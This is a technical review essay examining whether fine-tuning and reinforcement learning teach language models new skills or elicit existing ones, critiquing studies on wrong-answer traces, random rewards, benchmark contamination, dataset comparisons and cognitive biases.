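| Reasoning phrases removed | 62.3 (20%), 65.9 (50%), 63.0 (100%) |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3 (33%), 57.2 (67%), 56.1 (100%) |
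| Steps deleted | 62.3 (33%), 53.5 (67%), 49.5 (100%) |
| Steps replaced with foreign ones | 63.7 (33%), 52.0 (67%), 44.5 (100%) |

(The paper's own table prints an average of 56.7 for the untuned model, but the four scores beside it average 54.2, which is also the figure in the paper's text.)

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of individual steps hardly does, but their scores support a weaker claim. Training on wrong final answers lowered the score by 3.2 points, which is roughly a quarter of the 12 or so points gained from training. When a third of the steps were affected, shuffling or deleting steps did slightly more harm than wrong answers, and using steps from other solutions did slightly less. Structural changes stood out as more harmful than content changes only when more of the steps were affected. Small differences are also weak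 evidence, because removing a fifth of the reasoning phrases did more harm than removing all of them, and one of the four benchmarks, the AIME 2024 competition, has just 30 problems.

When 70 per cent of the digits in the training data were replaced, the model kept about two-thirds of the gain. When all of them were replaced, it could solve almost nothing, although the untuned model could do arithmetic well. Digit frequencies may explain the difference. If a program replaces each digit with probability 0.7 and draws the new one evenly from ten, the right digit still appears with probability 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37, and each wrong digit with probability 0.07. A model that learns these frequencies and picks the most likely digit will still calculate correctly. If the program replaces every digit, each of the ten has a probability of 0.1, so the model learns to write digits at random.

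Models tuned on traces with damaged structure copied the style of a reasoning model but got no benefit from it. After training on fully shuffled steps, over 92 per cent of responses opened with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. After training with two-thirds of the steps deleted, the model used 45 times as many reasoning phrases as before and wrote nine times as much, but its average score was slightly lower than without tuning. If the gain from intact traces is a change of format, as the superficial alignment hypothesis holds, then "format" has to include how each step depends on the ones before it, which is much broader than the word's usual meaning.

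Correct solutions aren't enough to raise a model's score either. When Li and colleagues trained a model on short textbook-style solutions from a public dataset, its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 84.8 to 70.4 per cent. Training on QwQ's long solutions instead raised it from 84.8 to 89.2 per cent.

They also gave each untuned model many attempts at the OlympiadBench problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Tuning on 17,000 long traces did about as well as 2 to 16 attempts without tuning. Untuned Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 10 per cent of the problems even with eight attempts, and tuning improved it very little. Under Li and Liu's definition, these gains count as elicitation if the budget is 16 attempts.

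### Solutions sorted by their final answers

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared training on right and wrong answers on a larger scale. They drew 3,000 maths problems, had the small model Qwen3-4B attempt each one 16 times, and sorted the 48,000 solutions into 22,222 with correct answers and 25,778 with incorrect ones. They then tuned separate copies of several models on each set and tested them on five maths benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

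| Model | Attempts that were right (%): untuned / correct traces / incorrect traces | Problems solved at least once in 16 attempts (%): same order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 / 26.5 / 25.9 | 50.5 / 57.5 / 56.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 / 42.8 / 43.2 | 62.8 / 69.6 / 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 / 39.2 / 38.0 | 56.3 / 68.1 / 67.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 / 29.2 / 26.7 | 49.3 / 60.7 / 59.8 |

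Across these models and two versions of the training loss, incorrect traces produced 94.7 per cent of the gain that correct traces did. For Llama, the share was lower, at 79 per cent with the standard loss. The two sets of traces aren't perfectly matched, since the incorrect set is 16 per cent larger and has a higher proportion of hard problems, because Qwen3-4B got those wrong more often. But a gap this small is hard to explain if the models were learning correct answers.

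The tuning mostly made the model more reliable. Untuned Qwen3-1.7B got 6.9 per cent of its attempts right, yet it solved half of the problems at least once. Tuning nearly quadrupled the share of correct attempts and raised the share of problems solved at least once by about seven percentage points. Those seven points don't prove a new ability, because a model that succeeds more often per attempt will also solve more problems at least once.

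Yu and colleagues ran two further tests of whether the models were learning answers. First, they retested a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on its training problems, for which it had seen only wrong answers. Its accuracy still rose by 21.5 points, compared with 23.3 for the copy tuned on correct traces. Second, they tuned an 8B model on 444 problems, all of which it had already solved at least seven times out of eight. Its scores on other problems rose about as much as they did after training on the 3,000 random ones. The model had little to learn from those 444 answers, but the way of working towards them may have been new to it. Yu and colleagues think it was. In their view, tuning doesn't teach the model facts, but it does teach a habit of structured reasoning that organises what the model already knows.

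Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, compared wrong traces with correct solutions written by people. They tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, on either human solutions or traces from the larger Gemma-2-27B. On MATH-500, the small model scored 17 per cent after training on human solutions, 19 per cent with the larger model's wrong answers and 23 per cent with its right ones. On GSM8K, the scores were 29, 40 and 38 per cent, in the same order.

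Their explanation is that text from a related model is easier to learn from because it is closer to what the tuned model would write anyway. To test this, they had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions without changing the substance. Paraphrasing raised a 9B model's MATH-500 score from 30 to 37 per cent, higher than with either set of model-written traces.

The paraphrasing result is interesting, but beating the human solutions by two points is less impressive than it sounds. Chandra and colleagues report the highest test accuracy each model reached at any point in training, which inflates all the scores. Untuned Gemma-2-2B also scored 17 per cent on MATH-500 when the prompt contained four solved examples, so training on the human solutions had added nothing measurable beyond what a good prompt could do.

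The evidence in *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) is weaker still. Fan and colleagues wanted to shorten the reasoning of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and tuned it on either 1,000 reasoning traces of mixed correctness or only the 421 with correct answers. The model tuned on the full set scored 50.0 per cent on the AIME 2025 competition and 53.3 per cent on the HMMT 2025 competition, while the model tuned on correct traces alone scored 43.3 and 33.3 per cent. Fan and colleagues take this to show that wrong traces teach a model how to reason. But the full set is more than twice as large, and size alone could explain its advantage. They also found that filtering removed many of the longest traces, which came from difficult problems. And both sets made the model considerably worse on AIME 2025, where it had scored 73.3 per cent before tuning.

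### How much of a wrong solution is right

One problem in Yu and colleagues' data asks for the product of 8/4, 12/8, 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves 2008/4, or 502. The incorrect trace includes the pattern, the fractions and an explanation of the cancelling, but it starts the count at 2 instead of 1 and ends with 503/2. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their incorrect traces are nearly correct in this way, and that their conclusion applies more to local errors than to reasoning that fails completely.

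Chandra and colleagues checked ten wrong-answer traces and ten right-answer traces by hand from each of two models. Of the wrong-answer traces, six of Gemma's and seven of Qwen's had only minor errors. Of the right-answer traces, four of Gemma's and two of Qwen's were fundamentally flawed. In one, Gemma was asked how many ways a student could choose four courses. It counted some cases twice, missed others, and reached the correct total of nine by luck. If this tiny sample is representative, Gemma's right and wrong traces contained about the same amount of sound reasoning. Sorting by final answer would then make a poor control dataset, because it would leave in most of the sound reasoning it is meant to remove.

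Chandra and colleagues also tested the effect of reasoning that is bad throughout. They prompted Gemma-2-27B to write completely flawed solutions, which contained invented formulas and false lemmas. They then tuned Gemma-2-2B on mixtures of these solutions and Gemma-2-27B's correct-answer traces.

| Share of completely flawed traces | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 23 |
| 25% | 18 |
| 50% | 14 |
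| 75% | 12 |
| 100% | 8 |

The untuned model scored 12 per cent without any examples in its prompt, so training only on flawed solutions made it worse. The decline also limits how much the paper can explain by similarity to the model's own writing. At the start of training, the flawed solutions were about as predictable to the model as the correct ones and far more predictable than human solutions, but this did not make up for their mathematical errors.

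The effect of training on wrong answers also depends on the task. In Countdown, a number puzzle, the solver must reach a target by combining three or four given numbers, each used once. Chandra and colleagues kept only wrong traces that followed the rules, so their main fault was missing the target. Three models scored between 16 and 21 per cent when tuned on these traces, and between 34 and 38 per cent when tuned on successful ones. The arithmetic in a failed attempt may be flawless, but the attempt contains no example of finding the right combination, which is the point of the puzzle.

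Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025), in *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, found by far the largest effect of wrong answers. They tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B on reasoning about a reading-comprehension dataset and tested it on BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes. Each BBQ question comes with a short passage about people of, for instance, different nationalities. Some passages contain the answer. Others don't, and the right response is to say so instead of falling back on a stereotype. These are the scores on the nationality questions:

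| Training traces | Answer in the passage (%) | Answer not in the passage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 15.3 |
| Correct only | 94.5 | 80.4 |
| Correct and incorrect | 82.3 | 57.3 |
| Incorrect only | 15.0 | 13.7 |

The questions about age and religion show the same pattern. Incorrect traces made almost no difference where the untuned model was already failing, but severely reduced its performance where it had been doing well. Kabra and colleagues conclude that flawed reasoning is actively harmful. This is plausible because the main step in a reading-comprehension trace is finding the answer in the passage, and a wrong answer usually means that step failed. In a long maths solution, many parts can still be correct despite one mistake.

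Wording might also explain this result, because Kabra and colleagues used exact matching both to sort the training traces and to score the test. A trace with the right answer in unusual wording would count as incorrect, and a model tuned on many such traces might learn that wording and fail the test because of it. The exact-match scores alone can't show whether the model read poorly or just phrased its answers differently. Either way, the maths results don't contradict Kabra and colleagues. They show that tuning still works when mostly sound reasoning contains mistakes, not that correctness doesn't matter.

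### Random rewards in reinforcement learning

All the experiments above use supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers to a problem, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward is 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. The model sees no worked solutions, so it can learn which answers are right only from the reward.

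In 2025, Shao and colleagues replaced the reward for correct answers with a random one. Random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Random rewards did not produce similar gains in Llama or OLMo 2.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment. One reward was decided by a coin toss, and another was given when the model matched the wrong answer it had produced most often. Both noticeably improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse. The instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model gained only marginally.

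Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from the model, the training procedure or the test. Researchers have proposed explanations of each kind.

### Prompts, clipping and strong habits

Part of the gain is an artefact of the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowers the scores of the base models, which had not trained with it. Training with the template therefore starts from an artificially low score. The untuned model scored about as well as the final trained models when it was run without the template and always output the most likely token. Much of the apparent improvement came from the model adapting to the template, which resembles the jump in format compliance that Kung and Peng measured in T5.

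Another explanation concerns a detail of the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets an advantage $\hat{A}$, which is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if below. Let $r$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Leaving out averages and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, training tries to raise

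$$\min\big(r\hat{A},\ \operatorname{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

The clip function holds $r$ between the two limits, so moving a token's probability past a limit in the favoured direction doesn't improve the objective. With random rewards, $\hat{A}$ is positive or negative by chance, so the upward and downward pushes cancel on average within the limits but not outside them.

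When $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.05 has an upper limit of 0.06. Above that limit, a high random reward no longer raises the token's probability, but a low one still lowers it. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have an upper limit of 1.08, which is impossible to reach, so only its lower limit of 0.72 can apply. Below 0.72, a low reward no longer lowers its probability, but a high one still raises it. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely tend to become likelier. Random rewards can therefore strengthen the model's existing tendencies even though they contain no information.

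*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes clipped training under random rewards as mainly changing the entropy of the output (how widely the model spreads its probability over the options), without using any information from the rewards. The paper also warns that low entropy can accompany poor solutions, so making the model more certain does not replace a real reward.

The benefit of stronger habits depends on how good the habits are. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and two wrong answers with probability 0.3 each. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one, a simple way to sharpen the distribution, raises the right answer's probability to 0.47. If the right answer starts at 0.2 and the wrong ones at 0.5 and 0.3, the same operation lowers it to 0.11. On this view, random rewards work when the model's habits happen to suit the task.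 Wu and colleagues consider a version of this idea, which they call strong math capacity. Under this hypothesis, Qwen is good enough at mathematics for even noisy updates to help, while Llama isn't.

### Test problems in the pretraining data

Wu and colleagues argue instead that the benchmark was contaminated, meaning Qwen had seen the test during pretraining, and that spurious rewards only prompt it to recall the answers. To check for contamination, they gave each model the first 60 per cent of a problem's text and counted how often it produced the rest word for word.

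| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6 per cent of the truncated MATH-500 problems, and Llama to 2.4 per cent. Qwen could hardly have done this without having memorised the text. The contrast between its results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME competition makes the case stronger.

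Still, a model can memorise problems without that causing its score to rise. Wu and colleagues therefore built a clean benchmark, RandomCalculation, in which a program generates long arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations, with answers such as 8586.00036544592. Nobody can have published these problems before Qwen was trained. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on such problems, true rewards improved it steadily, beyond what they regard as the base model's ceiling. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. Inverted rewards, which rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones, quickly ruined its performance.

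Their conclusion that contamination, rather than strong math capacity, explains the result doesn't quite follow, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than its novelty. It requires long, exact arithmetic, while MATH-500 requires finding a method. Qwen may have excellent habits for competition problems and poor ones for calculating fifteen-digit answers. Strengthening those habits would then help on MATH-500 and fail on RandomCalculation, even if Qwen had memorised nothing. Newly written competition problems would have been a better control.

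Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen's responses changed less during training on MATH-500 than on RandomCalculation, which they interpret as recall. But the responses would also change less if the model became more confident in solutions it could already work out.

The other evidence about contamination also has gaps. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that none of the datasets it used for reinforcement learning appear among the listed training sources of Qwen2.5-Math. That makes it less likely that Qwen had already memorised the problems used in this training, but Wu and colleagues are concerned with the test problems.

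*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to memorisation and claims to identify the layers in which training switches the model from reasoning to recall. But in its tests, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes much of the conclusion, because clipping or learning to follow the template better would also turn some wrong answers into right ones.

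Contamination is the best-documented difference between Qwen and Llama in this dispute, and it probably accounts for some of the gain, though how much is unclear. The explanations are also compatible, since a memorised answer may be the kind of already likely output that clipped updates make even more likely.

### Reading a gain that does not depend on the signal

When random rewards raise a model's score, the information in the rewards can't be the cause. This alone doesn't show that the model already had the skill, because recalling leaked answers or recovering from an unfamiliar template can also raise scores. To separate these explanations, researchers can try several prompts on the untuned model to detect a template effect, give it many attempts to see which problems it could already solve, and test on new problems to rule out leaked answers.

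The training signal can still matter. On MATH-500, random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from true rewards. On RandomCalculation, they produced no reliable gain, but true rewards still worked. Someone who tested only Qwen on MATH-500 would wrongly conclude that the content of the reward hardly matters.

The experiments with wrong solutions hold up better against this objection. Yu and colleagues found nearly equal gains from correct and incorrect traces in both Llama and Qwen. The gains were also nearly equal on AIME 2026, a competition held after the release of all four models they tuned, where the average score rose from 1.3 per cent to 5.5 with correct traces and 5.6 with incorrect ones. These numbers are small, but leaked answers can't explain them. Unlike random rewards, which carry no information about mathematics, a wrong solution may contain a page of correct reasoning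 before an error in its last line, so a model that improves after training on such solutions may well be learning from the correct parts.

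## Comparisons across many datasets and base models

Researchers have also compared unaltered datasets on very different subjects. In these comparisons, a model's behaviour after tuning depends heavily on the base model. The dataset still affects which tests the model does well on, but this is easy to miss because gains on one test can cancel losses on another.

### Similar averages, different profiles

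In an early comparison, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), Wang, Ivison and colleagues tuned a separate copy of LLaMA-13B on each of 12 public instruction datasets. They tested each copy on six benchmarks, including TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages), a set of programming problems, and a version of AlpacaEval that compares responses with those of an older OpenAI model. Five of the datasets produced average scores within 1.5 points of each other.

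| Tuning data | MMLU | Coding | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | BBH | TyDiQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 28.6 | 14.5 | – | 39.3 | 43.2 | – |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 29.9 | 9.5 | 21.9 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.0 |
| Baize | 43.7 | 28.7 | 10.0 | 21.9 | 38.7 | 33.6 | 29.4 |
| Flan V2 | 50.6 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 3.2 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 29.8 |
| Code-Alpaca | 42.5 | 34.2 | 13.5 | 15.8 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 30.1 |
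| Dolly | 45.6 | 31.0 | 18.0 | 13.7 | 28.4 | 46.5 | 30.5 |

The models tuned on Flan V2, a sample of the Flan collection, and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, have similar averages in the last column, but their scores on individual tests differ. The Flan V2 model solved half as many programming problems as the Code-Alpaca model and scored eight points higher on MMLU. If tuning caused a uniform shift, the changes would have the same pattern across tests as well as the same size, and an average can only measure the size.

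However, different profiles don't prove that the models learned different skills. TyDiQA measures how many words a response shares with a short reference answer. If the reference is "1969" and the model writes "The landing took place in 1969", the answer is right but scores only 29 out of 100, because one word in six matches. Training on GPT4-Alpaca, whose responses are about five times as long as Flan V2's, lowered the TyDiQA score from 43.2 to 23.5. AlpacaEval win rates, by contrast, rose with the number of different tokens in a model's responses, with a correlation of 0.96. A dataset that only teaches a model to write longer answers could therefore lower its TyDiQA score and raise its AlpacaEval win rate.

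The coding scores are harder to attribute to style, because programs are graded by whether they pass tests. Coding data helped but wasn't necessary. GPT4-Alpaca, which contains general instructions, raised the coding score to 36.6, higher than Code-Alpaca did. Relevant data made a bigger difference in maths, where tuning on a collection of worked reasoning raised the GSM8K score from 14.5 to 40.0. The next best dataset raised it to 27.0.

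Wang and colleagues also tuned four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture of seven datasets. The models' average scores ranged from 22.2 (OPT) to 45.7 (LLaMA-2). That range is about as wide as the one across the 12 datasets with LLaMA-13B, from 20.9 to 42.0. But the 12 datasets also differed in size, from 15,000 to 210,000 examples, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of their content.

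### A thousand tuned models

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, removed the difference in size. They took 12 base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, some trained mainly on English and others on Chinese or Japanese. They tuned each model on ten English datasets, with 1,000 random examples from each, using both full-parameter tuning and LoRA. Three datasets contained general instructions, two contained code, two contained maths, and three came from Flan. Including some extra runs on mixed and larger datasets, they did 1,070 training runs, 11 of which ran out of memory. They tested the tuned models on 12 benchmarks. The main analysis covers ten of the base models, because the other two were evaluated under inconsistent conditions.

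Averaged over the base models, the content of the datasets clearly affected the results. The two maths datasets helped especially on the maths benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K. Magicoder, a coding dataset, raised the coding scores and helped on a wider range of other tests than the maths data did. Alpaca and UltraChat, two general datasets, improved scores on most benchmarks. LIMA, also a general dataset, helped less than either of them, although Zhou and colleagues had selected its examples with great care.

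The Flan data lowered most scores. The exception was Natural Questions, a test built from real users' questions, where the score rose. Harada and colleagues attribute this gain to a match in domain, but one of the three Flan datasets contains examples from Natural Questions itself. The gain could come from facts in those examples or from practice at giving very short answers, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

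Other results favour the elicitation account. Tuning on English data also improved performance on Japanese and Chinese versions of MMLU. The Chinese version includes questions about Chinese law and traditional medicine, and a thousand English examples of programming or general instructions are very unlikely to have taught the models those subjects. The models more likely learned to answer multiple-choice questions using what they already knew.

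It is harder to tell how large any of these effects were. The heat map of average changes uses min-max scaling for each benchmark. In its standard form, this turns the gain $g_d$ from dataset $d$ into

$$s_d = 2\,\frac{g_d - g_{\min}}{g_{\max} - g_{\min}} - 1$$

so that the best dataset gets 1 and the worst gets −1. Suppose the ten datasets change one score by between 0.1 and 0.6 points, and another by between −5 and 25 points. Both columns will run from −1 to 1 and look equally dramatic. In the first, the dataset with −1 actually raised the score slightly. The scaled map therefore shows which datasets did better than others on a benchmark, but not whether the difference was worth caring about.

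All the models also answered in the same question-and-answer template, without solved examples in the prompt. The base models had not been trained on this template, so Harada and colleagues warn that their scores may differ from published ones. Some of the gain over the base model may come only from following the format better, as with T5 in Kung and Peng's experiment. This affects the gains that all datasets share more than the differences between them.

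### What five principal components can show

Harada and colleagues also claim that the datasets have broadly similar effects. They tabulated the changes in benchmark scores, with a row for each combination of base model and dataset and a column for each benchmark. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. About five components explained over 90 per cent of the variance in the changes. They conclude that there is "a considerable degree of similarity in how different datasets influence SFT outcomes".

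This is weak evidence for that conclusion. A table with 12 columns has at most 12 components, so needing five of them is only modest compression. The benchmarks also overlap. Three are versions of MMLU, two test maths, two test coding and two test open-ended responses. Counting BoolQ, Natural Questions and TruthfulQA separately makes seven groups. If the benchmarks within each group always rose and fell together, the groups were unrelated to each other, and every column had the same variance, five components would explain (3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1)/12, or 83 per cent, of the variance. Overlap between the benchmarks could therefore produce most of the reported figure even if tuning changed seven unrelated things.

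A more basic problem is that PCA normally starts by subtracting the average of each column. If every dataset had exactly the same effect on every model, all the rows would be identical and nothing would be left to analyse. The 90 per cent describes the pattern of the differences between rows and is silent on their size. To measure uniformity, one could instead split the gain of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ after tuning on dataset $d$ into four parts:

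$$g_{m,d,b} = \mu_b + \alpha_{m,b} + \delta_{d,b} + \varepsilon_{m,d,b}$$

Here $\mu_b$ is the average gain on the benchmark, $\alpha$ is the part that depends on the base model, $\delta$ is the part that depends on the dataset, and $\varepsilon$ is the rest, including any effect of particular pairings of model and dataset. A uniform shift would make $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ small compared with $\mu_b$ and $\alpha$.

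Harada and colleagues instead report how gains correlate across base models. The gains were quite similar, especially within a family such as Llama or Mistral, and the main language of pretraining made surprisingly little difference. This similarity is ambiguous because two models' gains can correlate for different reasons. Every dataset might raise GSM8K more than TruthfulQA in both models, which would fit a uniform shift. But the gains would also correlate if maths data raised maths scores and code data raised coding scores in both models, and that would not fit a uniform shift.

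The correlations between datasets are more informative, and they are evidence against the idea that all datasets have the same effect. Two datasets could have similar effects in one base model and unrelated or even conflicting effects in another, so a dataset's effect depends on both its content and the base model. Correlations between benchmarks were much more stable across models. The maths tests, for example, stayed closely correlated.

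### Why the models cluster by family

The strongest apparent evidence for uniformity is a map of 757 tuned models. Harada and colleagues recorded each model's log-likelihoods (the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to text) on 1,950 benchmark questions, then plotted the models using t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a plane. The models separated almost perfectly by base model and only weakly by tuning data.

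We would expect tuned models to cluster by base model even if different datasets had very different effects, because pretraining on trillions of tokens shapes the log-likelihoods far more than 1,000 examples can. Suppose two base models are 100 units apart on the map, and that tuning on maths data moves them both five units north while tuning on code data moves them both five units south. The four tuned models will form two clusters, one for each base model, even though the two datasets had opposite effects. To compare the effects of tuning, one would have to subtract each base model's log-likelihoods from those of its tuned versions before drawing the map.

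The map also shows how three of the models changed over ten passes through the data. The points moved towards a common region whatever the dataset, which Harada and colleagues interpret as a shared direction of "instruction-following". This is better evidence because it compares different datasets within the same base model, and it fits the idea that all ten datasets taught the same habit of answering in the template. But t-SNE is designed to preserve close neighbours and can distort larger distances, and a shared movement on a plane could hide differences among the other 1,948 dimensions. The map is also based on log-likelihoods rather than scores, so two models close together on it can still differ in how many maths problems they solve.

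The small training sets limit what any of these comparisons can show about acquisition. Harada and colleagues tried 20,000 examples on three models and found no consistent advantage. However, *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports that the type of training data made a large difference at 1,920 examples, although performance peaked at 240 examples for every type.

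### Predictable data and topical similarity

Harada and colleagues looked for a property of the data that predicts how much a model will improve, and the best they found was perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a model finds a text. For a dataset of $N$ tokens, *TuneAhead* (2026) defines it as

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_0(x_n \mid x_{<n})\Big)$$

where $p_0$ is the probability under the untuned base model. If the model gave every token a probability of one in eight, the perplexity would be 8, and if it predicted every token with certainty, the perplexity would be 1.

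Datasets with lower perplexity tended to bring larger gains across many models and benchmarks. Topical similarity was a much worse predictor. Harada and colleagues measured the similarity between each dataset and each benchmark with BERTScore, which uses an older language model, BERT, to compare texts. The correlation between this similarity and the gain was 0.112, which is not statistically significant and would explain only about one per cent of the variance.

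At first glance, this result strongly supports the elicitation account. The most useful data were those the model could already predict well, and which therefore contained the least new information for it to learn. Harada and colleagues interpret the result similarly, and it agrees with Chandra and colleagues' finding that text close to a model's own writing makes better training data.

But low-perplexity data may also help by making the model forget less. Any one dataset is irrelevant to most of the 12 benchmarks, so the average score depends largely on how well the model keeps its other abilities. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) found that higher-perplexity training data was associated with larger drops in performance on tasks other than the one being trained. On this reading, perplexity predicts how much a model forgets, which is compatible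 with real learning on the target task.

There were also only ten datasets, and the three from Flan lowered most scores. Their short factual answers may be hard for a base model to predict. If so, Flan alone could account for a good part of the correlation.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to topical similarity. A dataset has only one perplexity for a given base model, whatever the benchmark, so perplexity can't predict that maths data will help more on GSM8K than on a coding test. Topical similarity could in principle predict this, but the analysis is poorly suited to detecting it. With ten datasets and 12 benchmarks, only eight of the 120 pairs match maths data with maths tests or code data with coding tests, so an analysis of all the pairs could easily miss a strong effect in those eight. Harada and colleagues do acknowledge the gains within maths and coding. Their results show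 that perplexity is a good guide to which datasets are generally useful, but are also compatible with content determining where the gains appear.

### Changes in the middle layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. Harada and colleagues measured how far tuning moved the weights in each layer and compared this with the gain in accuracy. The weights moved most near the output, but the size of the change correlated most strongly with the gain in accuracy in the middle layers, about 60 per cent of the way up the stack. From around the same depth, tuning also raised the intrinsic dimension of the model's representations, which is roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe how they vary.

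They suggest that the middle layers contain a shared mechanism for following instructions, partly because the weight changes agreed most across models there. If so, developers might get most of the benefit by training only those layers. But the evidence is correlational, and they did not test this by tuning the middle layers alone. The evidence also doesn't distinguish between the two accounts, since a change in these layers could store a new skill or make better use of an old one.

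How the representations changed depended on the content of the training data. For one model, OLMo-7B, Harada and colleagues took examples from all ten datasets and checked how many of each example's 300 nearest neighbours came from the same dataset. After tuning on MathInstruct, fewer did for every dataset except the two maths ones. So the model still grouped maths problems together but became worse at telling other kinds of request apart. This is evidence against the idea that tuning has the same internal effect whatever the data, though it doesn't show that the model became better at maths.

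### Swapping the instruction data of two models

When two tuned models behave differently, the difference could come from the base models or from the tuning data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this by swapping the data, a method they call cross-tuning. Developers had tuned OLMo-7B on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5-11B on Flan. They used LoRA to tune each base model on both datasets, and cut Flan to 350,000 examples to match the size of Tulu-2. They trained 12 models, three for each combination of base model and dataset, with different random seeds that changed the order of the data and the starting values of the weights LoRA adds.

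They compared the models on 32 cognitive biases, or systematic departures from rational judgement. One is anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. In that test, the model chooses how much testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol, either directly or after being asked whether it intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. The bias score compares the two answers on a scale from −1 to 1, and is positive if the answer moved in the direction expected of people.

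Each model then has a list of 32 scores, which can be treated as a point in a 32-dimensional space. If the biases come from the tuning data, models tuned on the same dataset should be close together. If they come from the base model, models with the same base should be. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits. For each model, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to those in the other group. The silhouette is

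$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

averaged over all models. It is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap.

| How the models are grouped | OLMo and T5, 32 bias scores | OLMo and T5, 6,000 scenario scores | Llama2 and Mistral, scenario scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

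The middle column uses separate scores for the individual scenarios in each test. The last column, included as a check, covers six versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other groups had fully tuned on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a dataset of user-shared conversations. Grouping by base model fits best in all three columns. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining and that tuning adjusts them only slightly.

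The ranking is convincing, but all the silhouette scores are low. On the 32 bias scores, models with the same base were on average 11 per cent closer together than models with different bases, and models with the same tuning data were 4 per cent closer than models with different data. Much of the remaining variation came from chance. For example, when OLMo was tuned on Tulu-2 with three different seeds, its scores for status quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are) were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27.

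The experiment also can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of other differences between the base models, since T5-11B is larger than OLMo-7B and has a different architecture. The two tuning datasets may overlap, so swapping them may have changed less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues included Flan V2 data in the original Tülu mixture, and Tulu-2 may have kept some of it.

Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it is valid, illustrates the main finding. On one measure of it, OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero before tuning. After tuning, OLMo averaged −0.20 with Tulu-2 and −0.23 with Flan, while T5 averaged 0.08 and 0.10. The bias appeared only after tuning, but its direction depended on the base model and hardly at all on the tuning data. This pattern would be expected if tuning elicited a tendency that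 the base model already had but didn't visibly show.

### From biases to skills

The swap shows that the base model strongly influences behaviour that the tuning data doesn't target, but it doesn't show that skills also come from the base model. Neither Flan nor Tulu-2 was meant to teach anchoring or belief bias, whereas a maths dataset contains thousands of examples of what a maths test measures. Extending the conclusion to skills would require the same design with, say, a maths dataset and a legal dataset, and tests in both subjects.

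Itzhak and colleagues used MMLU, one measure closer to skill, to check that their training had worked. The swap can therefore also be read as a small experiment on exam questions.

| Base model | Untuned MMLU (%) | After Tulu-2 (%) | After Flan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 28.6 | 46 | 47 |
| T5-11B | 23.0 | 47 | 51 |

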